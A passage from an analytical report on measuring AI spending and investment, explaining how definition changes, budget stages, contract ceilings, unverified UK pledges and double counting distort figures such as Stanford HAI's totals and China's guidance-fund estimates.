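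A larger break occurs between two editions of NITRD's figures. An earlier table put AI research for 2024 at $2.98 billion, the amount Congress had enacted, but the May 2026 supplement gives $3.91 billion for the same year. Some of the increase is a normal revision from planned to actual spending, but most of it seems to come from adding defence research. NITRD describes the earlier series as non-defence, while the later total includes about $0.8 billion of Pentagon research. The division is not entirely clear, because the earlier list of contributing agencies includes some Pentagon offices.

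An analyst who took 2023 from the earlier table and 2024 from the new supplement would find growth of 25 per cent, while the earlier table on its own shows a fall of about 5 per cent. The analyst could not tell from the two numbers that the definition had changed, because both editions come from the same office and call the total AI R&D.

### The Census Bureau's question about AI

Survey results can jump when a few words in a question change. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects answers every two weeks from a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. From September 2023 to October 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write adverts should have answered no in October and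 yes in November.

The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10 per cent in September 2025 to 17.3 per cent in November, according to Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The survey question was reworded between those months. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) found that the share had risen by 3.9 percentage points over the year to September under the old wording. At that pace, two months would add about 0.7 points, so roughly nine tenths of the 7.3-point increase came from the new question.

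The new series has since risen more slowly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8 per cent for early May 2026, 2.5 points above the first reading under the new wording. Someone who compared May 2026 with September 2025, when the old wording was still in use, would report that AI use had doubled in eight months.

Chart labels can also be out of date after a definition changes. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census researchers Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that the Bureau revised the wording in November 2025, but the note under their charts still defines AI use as use "in producing goods or services". Anyone who copies a chart and its note will attach the old definition to the new numbers.

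The narrow question also distorted comparisons between countries. Surveys of workers find that Americans use AI at work more than Europeans do, while surveys of firms seemed to show that European businesses were ahead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this discrepancy to wording. The European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. For use in production alone, the paper finds a rate of about 7 per cent for American firms in early 2025 and 4 per cent for firms in the European Union. Several early papers had taken the low American figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

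### Repairing a break

The best fix is to recalculate earlier figures under the new definition. The NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering, did this after the White House budget office narrowed the official definition of "development" in 2016. It removed two categories of Pentagon spending from its development totals for every year in the table, so the change in definition does not look like a cut in spending. This works only if the agency still has records detailed enough to reclassify.

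If it doesn't, statisticians can link the two series. They measure one year under both definitions, divide the new figure by the old one, and multiply all the earlier figures by that ratio. In the invented example below, a ministry widens its definition of AI research to include robotics in 2025 and recalculates its 2024 figure under the wider definition. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Old definition | New definition | Linked series |
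|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | | 150 |
| 2023 | 110 | | 165 |
| 2024 | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| 2025 | | 198 | 198 |

The ratio is 180 ÷ 120, or 1.5, and the linked figure for 2022 is 100 × 1.5, or 150. Without the overlap year, a reader would see 120 followed by 198, a rise of 65 per cent. With it, the reader can see that the change in definition accounts for a factor of 1.5 and real growth in 2025 for a factor of 1.1, or 10 per cent, since 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65.

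Linking is accurate only if the ratio between the two definitions was the same in earlier years. Suppose the ministry had spent only $20 million on robotics in 2022, compared with $60 million in 2024. The true 2022 total under the new definition would be $120 million, not $150 million, and spending would have grown by 50 per cent between 2022 and 2024 instead of the 20 per cent in the linked series. The error arises because linking applies the old series' growth rate to the added part, however fast that part actually grew. This is a serious weakness for AI, because governments and statistics agencies tend to widen a definition when the newly included activity is growing quickly.

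The ratio of new to old figures can also differ between the parts of a total. The Census Bureau replaced its old question outright, so the only available link is between neighbouring survey rounds, and the national ratio is about 1.7. Allen compared the old and new results in five large industries and found that the reported rate rose by 47 per cent in professional services (a ratio of about 1.5) and 159 per cent in manufacturing (about 2.6). Applying the national ratio to manufacturing's old rate of about 4.7 per cent gives 8 per cent, but the new survey found about 12. An analyst who needs figures by industry has to link each industry separately, and the results will no longer add up exactly to the linked national figure.

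Applying a ratio from another country is even riskier. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed researchers used this pattern to predict that about 34 per cent of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Census Bureau widened its question that November, it found 17 per cent. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the European survey's list of specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses that a single general question misses.

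The Pentagon series cannot be linked with a ratio. Linking requires two definitions of roughly the same thing and at least one year measured under both, but the $1.8 billion for AI and the $13.4 billion for autonomy only partly overlap. The AI figure probably included software unrelated to drones, and the autonomy figure included drones that have little to do with AI. A forecaster who wants a trend in the Pentagon's AI spending should end the old series at 2025 and start a new one, because projecting through the break would count the change of category as growth.

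## Money announced, money committed and money spent

Almost all of the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for drone warfare in 2027 depended on a bill that Congress had not passed. A request is an early stage of public spending, and agencies never receive some of the money they request. Published figures on AI come from every stage, and many are labeled "investment" or "spending" regardless of stage.

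### The stages

The table follows an invented ministry programme through six stages.

| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What a government or fund hopes that it and its partners will spend | $1 billion by 2030 |
| Announcement | A public promise to spend, usually over several years | $600 million over five years |
| Appropriation | A law that lets an agency commit money | $120 million for 2026 |
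| Contract ceiling | The most that the agency can buy under a contract | $300 million over four years |
| Obligation | Money that the agency has legally bound itself to pay, for example by placing an order | $80 million in 2026 |
| Payment | Money that has left the agency's account | $30 million in 2026 |

A journalist could report any of these figures as the ministry's AI spending, although the largest is 33 times the smallest. The ceiling is higher than the appropriation because it also covers orders in later years, for which parliament has not yet voted money. Companies similarly announce a project, raise finance, sign contracts and pay builders, and they can drop out at any stage before the last.

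If one country's figure comes from an early stage and another's from a late one, the ratio between them depends partly on how far along each programme is. No standard discount can correct for this, because some programmes spend nearly everything they announce and others spend very little. Mixing stages also distorts trends. A forecaster who took the ministry's $600 million announcement for 2025 and its $30 million of payments for 2026 would report a 95 per cent cut to a programme that was just getting started. Adding the stages together counts some money twice, since the $80 million of orders is part of the $600 million.

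Mixing stages causes less error when an analyst only needs a share. For Chinese applied research, Acharya and Arnold took AI's share from planned budgets and applied it to actual spending. This works as long as AI projects were about as likely to go ahead as other projects.

The 2018 figure for basic research grants is less reliable. It is the full value of grants that started that year, which assumes that the National Natural Science Foundation of China paid all of it in 2018. If the foundation pays grants out over several years, some of its 2018 payments went to older grants. Its AI grants had roughly doubled since 2014, so the older ones were smaller, and the foundation probably awarded more in 2018 than it paid out.

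### From $628 billion to a few billion in China's guidance funds

Guidance funds can pay out far less than their targets. In a typical fund, a central or local government body puts in a small amount of its own money and asks private investors, large companies and state-owned firms for much more. The fund then invests in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had announced more than a thousand such funds, with targets totaling over $1.7 trillion but only about $584 billion in committed capital.

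Some of the targets were never realistic. A fund in Hubei province aimed to bring in 1 trillion yuan of outside money, about a third of the province's annual output. Xinjiang planned a fund to attract "trillions" of yuan, in a region that produced less than 1 trillion a year.

In an appendix to their CSET paper, Acharya and Arnold worked down from targets like these to estimate how much the funds invested in AI businesses in 2018.

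| Step | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of 48 funds that might invest in AI | $628 billion | The list includes the funds that matter |
| Money raised by late 2018 | At most $209 billion | These funds raised the same share of their targets as guidance funds in general, at most a third |
| Money invested during 2018 | About $40 billion | They invested 20 per cent of their capital in a year |
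| Money invested in AI businesses | $2–8 billion | AI received 5 to 20 per cent |

The first step is generous because not all of the 48 funds specialised in AI. Acharya and Arnold compiled a list of major funds from published reports, news stories and experts' lists. They then picked by hand those that seemed to focus on AI, "strategic technologies" or emerging technology, so a fund that mostly backed chip factories could qualify.

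The second step applies an average to funds that may have done worse than average, since several of the 48 were only months old. Tianjin announced a 100 billion yuan AI fund in May 2018, and Shanghai announced one of the same size that September. Shanghai's fund did not begin operating until August 2019, when it had a tenth of its $15 billion target. In the calculation, it already has a third of that target, or $5 billion, in late 2018 and invests $1 billion of it that year.

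For the third step, the researchers used the investment rate of the "Big Fund", a central government fund for computer chips that is not a guidance fund but has better records than most. It invested 61 per cent of its initial capital in about three and a half years, or roughly 17 per cent a year, which they rounded up to 20. Most guidance funds plan to invest over up to ten years. At 10 per cent a year, the 48 funds would have invested about $21 billion in 2018, and the AI total would fall to between $1 billion and $4 billion.

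The last step has the least evidence. Acharya and Arnold had no data on what the funds bought, so they assumed that the AI share of guidance fund spending was about twice the few per cent they had found in government research programmes. The targets offer a rough check. The Tianjin and Shanghai funds together made up about 5 per cent of the $628 billion, so the low end of the range would be about right even if no other fund had put anything into AI. The high end would be right only if the other 46 funds had also put a substantial part of their money into AI.

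Acharya and Arnold call $2–8 billion an upper bound because they used a generous value wherever they had a choice, and they suspected the real figure was lower. The AI share could in principle have been more than 20 per cent, so this isn't a strict mathematical limit, but the generous values at the other steps would offset a good deal of any excess.

The government's own contribution was smaller still, because the targets include money from outside investors, which the calculation does not subtract. If the state supplied a quarter of the capital, its share of the $2–8 billion would be $0.5–2 billion.

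This result is almost the same size as the same paper's estimate of $2.0–8.4 billion for public AI research, and readers could easily confuse the two or add them together. Guidance funds buy stakes in companies, which may spend the money on marketing, salaries or buildings. Fund managers also tend to prefer established firms and industrial parks to risky start-ups, because the funds often absorb most of the losses and give up part of their returns to attract outside investors. The American counterpart of this money is private equity investment. Acharya and Arnold expected a comparison that included such investment on both sides to favour the United States.

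A South China Morning Post headline from May 2018 compared the Tianjin fund, at $16 billion, with a European Union plan to spend $1.78 billion on AI. On CSET's assumptions, the fund would have raised at most $5.3 billion and invested about $1 billion of it in a year, with much of the money coming from private investors. The fund may still have been large by European standards, but the headline made the usual mistake in such comparisons by setting a hoped-for total from many investors against one public budget.

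### Contract ceilings

Governments often buy software and services through umbrella contracts. In a framework agreement, the buyer and its suppliers agree on the terms and a maximum budget before the buyer places any orders. A dynamic purchasing system is an open list of approved suppliers who compete for each order. Buyers have good reason to set the maximum high, since exceeding it usually requires a new competition. They may end up ordering only a small fraction of it.

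Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports public AI contracts in the United States and Europe separately because the records differ. American records show each obligation (a legal commitment to spend), but European and British notices for umbrella contracts typically give only the maximum value, often without the contract's length. The headline totals for 2013 to 2024 are $20.4 billion for the United States and $3.7 billion for Europe, including the United Kingdom.

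The American total is 5.6 times the European total. Most of that gap comes from a difference in coverage, because the American figure includes $15.9 billion of grants and the European figure includes none. The United States obligated $4.6 billion through contracts and other flexible agreements, which is 1.25 times the European total. That ratio is too low, because the European figure includes contract ceilings that buyers may never reach. The size of the error is unknown, so the best conclusion is that the United States spent more on AI contracts over the period, by a factor above 1.25.

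The figures for single years are worse. Differences in recording probably explain at least part of Europe's apparent overtaking of the United States in 2024, when European contracts added $1.25 billion to the total and American ones $0.81 billion. The European series includes the full ceiling of a multi-year contract as soon as the buyer awards it, while the American series includes obligations as agencies place orders.

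The British series shows the same effect. The UK's total rose by about $600 million in 2021 and by only about $80 million in 2022. One or two very large umbrella contracts in 2021 would explain the drop better than a seven-eighths cut in British public bodies' use of AI, which is unlikely. Stanford HAI writes that spending in Europe is accelerating, and points out that 40 per cent of Germany's total for the 12 years came in 2024. Interest in buying AI probably did grow, but contract ceilings are a poor measure of how fast, and the chart labels them "public spending".

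American data also includes ceilings, labelled "potential value". The 1,319 Pentagon contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mention AI have a potential value of $90.7 billion, an average of about $69 million each. In Stanford HAI's data, the average American AI contract received $1.2 million in obligations and the median contract about $150,000. The $90.7 billion is 23 times what the whole federal government obligated through AI contracts between 2013 and 2024. The two counts use different search terms and cover different years, which might explain some of the gap but surely not most of it.

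Growth in potential value is therefore a weak guide to growth in spending. If an agency signs one ten-year agreement with a ceiling of $5 billion, the annual total of potential value can rise several times over before anyone has ordered anything. Potential value is still some evidence of what agencies intend to buy, since they rarely set up large contracts for things they don't want. A forecaster could use it as an early sign that obligations will rise, but should use obligations themselves to measure the size of the rise.

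### British pledges and the missing contract

Private pledges are harder to follow than public contracts, because companies don't have to publish what they spend on a particular pledge. In a March 2026 investigation of AI deals that the British government had promoted, the Guardian argued that some of the money was not real, that the data centres might not be new and that the promised jobs were unaccounted for.

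Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged there was no contract for a £1.9 billion investment, although a press release had stated that one was in place. The department also said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". The Guardian found that a site in Essex, where the British company Nscale had promised a data centre by the end of 2026, was still a scaffolding yard.

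The department rejected the phrase "phantom investments" and said that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since the government took office in July 2024. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was more careful in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*. He described the figures as a pipeline of projects at different stages, with working data centres in Lanarkshire and construction under way in parts of north-east England. He said nobody was claiming to be "operating sixty-eight billion or whatever of data centres today".

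Narayan is right that data centres take years to build, and an empty site in March 2026 does not prove a project has failed. But the department said the sector "has attracted" the money, which most readers would take to mean that investors had paid it or were obliged to. A pipeline total is also useful only if someone records which projects finish, shrink or disappear, and the department had said it was not auditing them.

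In October 2026 Microsoft ended its involvement in Nscale's data centre project at Loughton, Essex. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the site's connection to the electricity grid had slipped to the 2030s and that Nscale remained committed to the project. Microsoft was the only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026). A list of pledges drawn up in 2025 would still show about £2 billion for Loughton, but not the loss of its only announced customer or the delay to its grid connection.

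The Guardian later examined an £8.2 billion data-centre development in rural Scotland and concluded that the project had misrepresented its plans for supplying power, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). This is one newspaper's finding about one site, but it's sensible to check power for any such pledge, because a data centre can't run without it and a company can announce a site long before securing a supply.

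### How £100 billion compares with the official study

Six months before the department cited £100 billion, the UK government published its *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which found that dedicated AI companies (those whose main business is AI) raised £2.9 billion in equity in 2024. The government's press release that day, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, led with that figure.

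The study also counts 51 AI-related projects in 2024 by foreign companies investing in the UK, worth more than £15 billion. Most of that is infrastructure announced by Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and the data-centre firms Vantage and Virtus. The £2.9 billion is money that companies raised from investors, while the £15 billion is largely money that companies said they would spend on buildings and equipment.

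| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| £2.9 billion | 2024 | Equity raised by dedicated AI companies |
| Over £15 billion | 2024 | Capital investment in 51 inward projects |
| £8.3 billion | 2025 | Money raised by UK AI companies |
| £8.9 billion | First half of 2026 | Equity raised by UK companies tagged as AI |
| Over £100 billion | July 2024 to March 2026 | "Private investment" in the AI sector |

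City AM's *UK AI investment hits record £8.3bn* reports the 2025 figure, which is from research by Barclays Eagle Labs. The 2026 figure is the sum of two quarterly totals from DataCentreNews UK, £4.38 billion and £4.56 billion. These sources define AI companies differently from the official study, so the jump after 2024 is partly due to the change of definition. The jump also depends on very few deals. Eight rounds of more than £100 million made up almost 80 per cent of the money in the second quarter of 2026.

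The £100 billion is 34 times the official £2.9 billion, but that comparison is unfair to the government because the larger figure covers about 20 months and more kinds of money. Over roughly the same period, companies raised about £14 billion, counting half of the 2024 total, all of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Fundraising therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the claim. The rest is presumably pledged infrastructure, including at least some of the £15 billion from 2024.

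Even the £14 billion covers some projects outside Britain. The total includes the $2 billion that Nscale raised in March 2026 to build in Europe, North America and Asia, because the company is based in London.

National accounts offer a rough check, because they measure what businesses and governments have spent on buildings, equipment and software. Allas (2026), in *AI and growth*, calculates that investment averaged 18.8 per cent of GDP in the two years to mid-2026, compared with 18.6 per cent between 2014 and 2019. British GDP is around £3 trillion, so the difference is worth about £6 billion a year. Spending £100 billion in 20 months would have meant £60 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of GDP. Unless other investment fell by a similar amount, most of the £100 billion had not been spent.

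There are signs that some of it has. Business investment grew by 3.7 per cent a year after inflation in the same two years, up from 0.5 per cent a year in the two years before. Official data in August 2026 showed a surge in spending on computer hardware, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026). Allas concludes that AI may have contributed to the recovery, but that the data doesn't confirm it.

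In its rebuttal, the department also said the AI sector had grown 23 times faster than the wider economy. That figure probably comes from the sector study, in which the sector's value added (its contribution to GDP) rose by 103 per cent in 2024 while the whole economy's rose by 4.6 per cent. Part of the sector's rise came from the study covering 58 per cent more companies than the year before. These included 165 additional large firms, some of which had merely begun to describe their products as AI. Companies that do other things besides AI accounted for 96 per cent of the growth in revenue, while revenue at dedicated AI companies rose by 9 per cent.

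### Tracking what happens to a pledge

In December 2025, before the Guardian's investigation, the House of Commons science committee asked how the government would measure private investment linked to public spending on AI. Kendall (2025), then the Science Secretary, replied in a letter that the measures would depend on each programme and could include patents, publications, new jobs and "private sector investment generated". These measures could apply to any research programme. She named none specific to AI and did not explain how officials would check that a company had spent what it promised.

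A basic register of pledges would not be difficult to keep. It would record the amount of each pledge, the years it covers, whether the company had already announced the project, and whether there is a signed contract, planning permission and a date for grid power. Companies could report their spending once a year. Even without the spending reports, a register would have shown the department that it had no contract for the £1.9 billion, and would have shown the change at Loughton as soon as the grid date moved.

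Without such a record, a forecaster has to decide how much of each pledge to count. Stanford HAI left planned systems out of its tally of state-backed AI supercomputers because plans can change. That avoids counting projects that never happen but misses growth already under way. For a forecast several years ahead, it makes more sense to include pledges as a range and spread them over time. The backers of Stargate, for example, said in January 2025 that they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. A forecaster who took the first $100 billion as the low end and the full $500 billion as the high end would enter an average of $25–125 billion a year.

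## Investment totals: what is counted twice and what is left out

An investment total that includes only completed payments can still count some money twice or miss some of it. Many totals do both, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

Quid's data on AI deals, which Stanford HAI publishes in the AI Index, are useful for studying double counting and omissions. Journalists and governments quote them widely, and Stanford HAI gives enough detail to estimate how large some of the errors could be.

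### What the $581.69 billion contains

Stanford HAI puts global "corporate investment" in AI in 2025 at $581.69 billion. Quid reaches this total by adding four kinds of deal. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) defines each kind.

| Kind of deal | What happens | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | Investors put money into a private AI company | $344.66 billion |
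| Merger or acquisition | Two companies combine, or one buys the other | $214.44 billion |
| Minority stake or public offering | A buyer takes less than half of a company's shares, or a company sells shares to the public | $22.59 billion |

Money raised in a private funding round normally goes to the company, which can spend it on engineers and computers, while money paid in an acquisition goes to the company's owners. Suppose an AI company raises $300 million from investors over five years and a software firm then buys it for $1 billion. The $1 billion goes to the founders, staff and investors who held the shares, and the company has the same engineers, computers and bank balance as before. Quid would count $1.3 billion of corporate investment, although only $300 million paid for work on AI.

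Companies often pay for acquisitions with their own shares instead of cash. An acquisition can lead to more spending on AI if the new owner increases the acquired company's budget, but Quid doesn't record companies' internal budgets. Acquisition prices are still evidence of what buyers think AI companies are worth.

Without acquisitions, the 2025 total falls by 37 per cent, to $367 billion. Including them makes little difference to growth in 2025, because private investment and acquisitions both more than doubled, but it matters a lot over a longer period. In 2021 acquisitions came to $175 billion, more than the $145 billion of private investment. Between 2021 and 2025, total corporate investment, which includes acquisitions, grew by 61 per cent, while private investment grew by 137 per cent. A forecaster who used the corporate total to measure new money would therefore understate its growth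 by more than half.

Our World in Data publishes the same series in 2021 dollars. US consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so the $581.69 billion becomes roughly $490 billion in its version.

Some deals fit none of Quid's categories. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. Google got much of what an acquisition would have given it, but it bought no shares, so the deal has no obvious place in the total.

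### How $10 billion becomes $30 billion

The same money can also be counted twice when it passes from one organisation to another. In the invented ledger below, an analyst adds up every AI deal reported in a year.

| Event | Entry in the tally | New money from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pension funds pay into an AI investment fund | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| The fund invests all of it in an AI lab | $10 billion | 0 |
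| The lab buys a start-up from its founders | $4 billion | 0 |
| The lab spends the rest on a data centre | $6 billion | 0 |
| Total | $30 billion | $10 billion |

Every entry is accurate, but adding them together gives the wrong total. Quid counts neither payments into funds nor spending on data centres, so its corporate total for these events would be $14 billion. The analyst gets $30 billion by adding amounts from separate reports on fundraising and construction to Quid's figures.

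The right total depends on the question. Investors put in $10 billion, of which $6 billion bought equipment. The founders have the other $4 billion and can spend it on anything. If they invest it in another AI company, the tally rises to $34 billion with no new money from outside. An analyst can avoid this double counting by counting money at only one point, either when it enters AI companies or when the companies spend it.

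Money can also be counted twice when a chipmaker invests in its own customers. Nvidia was among the backers when Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in 2025, according to the quarterly *Venture Monitor* (2026) from the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association. Suppose Nvidia had supplied $500 million and the lab had spent it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia would have swapped chips for shares, and the lab would have $500 million of equipment, but the money would appear once as investment in AI and again as chip sales. Because both figures would rise, a forecaster might mistake them for two independent signs of demand.

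Deals of this type could be a large part of the total. In PitchBook's data, rounds with at least one corporate investor make up about two thirds of the value of American AI venture deals. But PitchBook counts the whole round, so the corporate investors' own contribution is smaller, and many of them don't sell anything to the start-ups they back.

Funds that invest in other funds are a particular problem in China. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that 73 per cent of the money from Chinese guidance funds goes into intermediate funds before it reaches a business. They put the guidance funds' total at $912 billion. Adding the investments of the first layer of intermediate funds to that total would count about $666 billion twice and give nearly $1.6 trillion. Beraja and colleagues avoided this by following the money through up to four layers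 and counting it where it reached an operating company.

Two countries can also claim the same project. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest $17.5 billion in AI infrastructure in India. India can list this as foreign investment, and the United States can list it as spending by an American company. Both claims are reasonable, but a world total that adds the two countries' figures would count the pledge twice, as $35 billion.

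Finally, an analyst can double count by adding up categories that overlap. PitchBook and NVCA group American start-ups by type of business, or "vertical", and one company can belong to several. The market values of the ten largest verticals, which include AI, software subscriptions and big data, add up to $14 trillion. But AI's $3.3 trillion is nearly 40 per cent of the whole market, so the whole market must be worth only a little over $8 trillion.

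### Three figures for Stargate

Stanford HAI's timeline of AI events in 2025 includes three large sums connected with Stargate, the American data-centre venture.

- In January, the partners (OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX) announced plans to invest up to $500 billion by 2029.
- In March, OpenAI raised $40 billion.
- In September, OpenAI signed a five-year contract worth $300 billion with Oracle, beginning in 2027, for computing capacity that is part of Stargate.

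Stanford HAI's timeline lists the $500 billion Stargate plan, OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle and OpenAI's $40 billion funding round. Stanford HAI doesn't add these up, but a reader using the timeline to total American AI investment would get $840 billion, much of it the same money counted more than once. Under the contract, OpenAI pays to use data centres that Oracle supplies, and those payments help to cover building costs that the Stargate plan probably already includes. Any part of the $40 billion that OpenAI puts into Stargate or pays to Oracle is also counted twice.

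The overlap is less than the full $300 billion. The payments also have to cover electricity, staff and Oracle's profit, and about two of the contract's five years fall after 2029. If OpenAI pays in equal instalments, $180 billion is due by the end of 2029. An analyst estimating the venture's spending on buildings and chips should start from the $500 billion plan alone, then check how much of it the partners have spent.

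Stanford HAI also charts the capital expenditure of large cloud companies, including Oracle. Adding this spending to the three sums would count Oracle's construction for OpenAI yet again.

### Why other trackers report different totals

Several organisations track investment in AI companies, and their totals for 2025 differ widely. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses data from Preqin, a financial data company. GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* gives PitchBook's worldwide figures, and TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026) gives Crunchbase's. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Rebound in Past Year Driven by AI and Mega-Rounds* (2026) gives another total.

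| Source | World | United States | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid, from Stanford HAI | $344.7 billion | $285.9 billion | 83% |
| PitchBook | About $270 billion | About $222 billion | 82% |
| Preqin, from the OECD | $258.7 billion | $194 billion | 75% |
| Crowdfund Insider | $226 billion | Not given | |
| Crunchbase | $211 billion | $166 billion | 79% |

The PitchBook amounts are its totals for all venture deals multiplied by AI's share of them. Quid's world total is 63 per cent higher than Crunchbase's. One likely reason is that Quid counts private equity, which often backs older companies, while the others focus on venture capital for young ones.

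The trackers also disagree about which companies are AI companies. Crunchbase and Preqin report almost the same amount of venture capital for all industries, about $422 billion and $427 billion. Crunchbase attributes half of its total to AI, while the OECD attributes 61 per cent of Preqin's, which accounts for nearly all of the $48 billion gap between their AI totals. PitchBook reports much more venture capital, $512 billion, but attributes only 52.7 per cent of it to AI, so its AI total is close to the OECD's partly by chance. Bain, a consulting firm, puts AI at just over a quarter of global venture funding in 2025. A quarter of any of these venture totals would be between $105 billion and $130 billion.

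Single deals can also have a large effect on the totals. According to PitchBook and NVCA, half the value of American venture deals in 2025 came from 0.05 per cent of the deals, which works out at about eight. The OECD, using Preqin data, puts the total for the world's five largest AI deals at nearly $63 billion. But OpenAI's $40 billion round, Anthropic's rounds of $15 billion and $13 billion, and a $14.8 billion deal for Scale AI add up to $82.8 billion. Preqin must therefore have left out, split up or only partly counted at least one of them.

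OpenAI's round is a likely source of part of the gap between Quid's and Preqin's American totals, because the OECD gives only $35.3 billion for all generative AI companies in 2025, less than that round alone. Quid's figure for generative AI is $170.9 billion, nearly five times as much. If Quid counted the OpenAI round in full and Preqin didn't count it at all, that would explain over 40 per cent of the gap.

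The disagreement affects Britain's ranking. The OECD puts UK investment at $13.8 billion, almost level with China's $13.9 billion, and attributes about half of it to three deals worth $6.7 billion. Quid's UK total is only $5.9 billion, less than those three deals combined, so Quid must have left out at least part of them or assigned it to another country or category.

The 324 deals with undisclosed prices in Quid's data matter much less. They would add $1.6 billion, less than half a per cent of Quid's total, if each were worth the OECD's median of $5 million. They would add about 6 per cent if each were worth Quid's average of $66.5 million.

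Growth rates differ even more than totals. The OECD finds that venture capital for AI was $257.3 billion in 2021 and $258.7 billion in 2025, so by its count investment only returned to its earlier peak. Quid finds that private investment more than doubled over the same four years. From 2023 to 2025, the OECD's total doubled, while those of Quid and Crunchbase more than tripled.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The OECD warns that Preqin often adds deals retroactively, especially small ones, which makes the latest year look low compared with earlier years. But small deals can't explain a gap of more than $100 billion in 2021, so most of that gap probably comes from which companies and deals each source counts.

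### The ratio of 23 to 1

Quid's ratio of 23 to 1 between American and Chinese private investment is for 2025 alone. Stanford HAI reports that American investment rose by 160 per cent that year and Chinese investment by 32 per cent, which implies a ratio of about 12 to 1 in 2024.

The gap in AI capability probably did not double in a year. A few very large American rounds caused much of the rise in the ratio of American to Chinese investment. Without OpenAI's $40 billion round, the 2025 ratio would be about 20. Since 2013, American companies have raised $757.3 billion and Chinese companies $131.8 billion, a ratio of 5.7. In 2025, the United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies and China had 161, a ratio of about 12.

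Other data give lower ratios. The OECD's figures for 2025 imply a ratio of 14 to 1 when deals are grouped by the country of the AI company, and 7 to 1 when grouped by the country of the investor. Investors based in China put $17.2 billion into AI companies worldwide, and American investors put in $124 billion. The figures by investor are less accurate, for two reasons.

- About $36 billion of investment has no identified investor country, so the OECD leaves it out.
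- When investors from several countries join a deal, the OECD divides the amount equally among the countries. If a Japanese investor supplied $9 billion of a round and an American one supplied $1 billion, each country would get $5 billion.

The OECD's and Quid's investment totals differ much more for China than for the United States. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, cites OECD figures for 2012 to 2024 of $598 billion in venture capital for American AI companies and $276 billion for Chinese ones. Quid's totals for 2013 to 2024 are about $471 billion and $119 billion. The extra year makes little difference because the OECD counts only $8.3 billion worldwide in 2012. The OECD's American total is 27 per cent higher than Quid's, and its Chinese total is 2.3 times as high.

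A likely reason is that the OECD counts many transport companies as AI. Its data include $147.4 billion invested in AI companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles between 2012 and 2022, 94 per cent of it in the United States and China. Such a broad definition would raise China's total by a larger proportion than America's, because China's is smaller. Whether the OECD data overstate China's AI investment or Quid's understate it would then depend on whether a company that makes cars with some self-driving features should count as an AI company.

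### China's guidance funds

The ratio of 23 leaves out China's guidance funds, which Beraja and colleagues estimate put $184 billion into AI firms. The researchers listed 1,863 guidance funds using two commercial databases of Chinese investment, which rely mostly on public or self-reported deals and may favour successful companies. They checked and extended the lists using official company registrations, which name each firm's shareholders. They traced more than 90 per cent of the money to 45,419 businesses.

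The researchers counted a business as an AI firm if the description in its registration contained an AI keyword. Their list includes "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million of the 80 million firms on the register qualified, and 9,623 of these had received money from guidance funds. A factory supplier that registered as a maker of automation equipment could qualify without using any AI. Quid's narrower search for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" would probably exclude it. The $184 billion therefore covers a wider group of companies than the $12.4 billion. It also includes each investment in full, however little AI the company does.

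Beraja and colleagues give 23 per cent as AI's share, but $184 billion is only 20 per cent of $912 billion. Most of the discrepancy would disappear if the 23 per cent referred only to money they could trace to businesses.

It is unclear what period the $912 billion covers and whether all of it was invested. The paper's introduction describes it as money invested in the decade to mid-2023, but its data section describes it as the funds' total capital, which could include money not yet invested. The paper's dataset starts in 2000. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, Stanford's centre on China's economy, says the funds invested the $912 billion "in the past decade", while Stanford HAI gives the period as 2000 to 2023. The annual average is 2.4 times as high if the money was spent over 10 years instead of 24.

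### Why the $184 billion can't simply be added

The $184 billion covers 24 years, so only part of it belongs in a total for 2025. Spread evenly, it comes to $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to the $12.4 billion gives $20.1 billion and lowers the ratio from 23 to 14.

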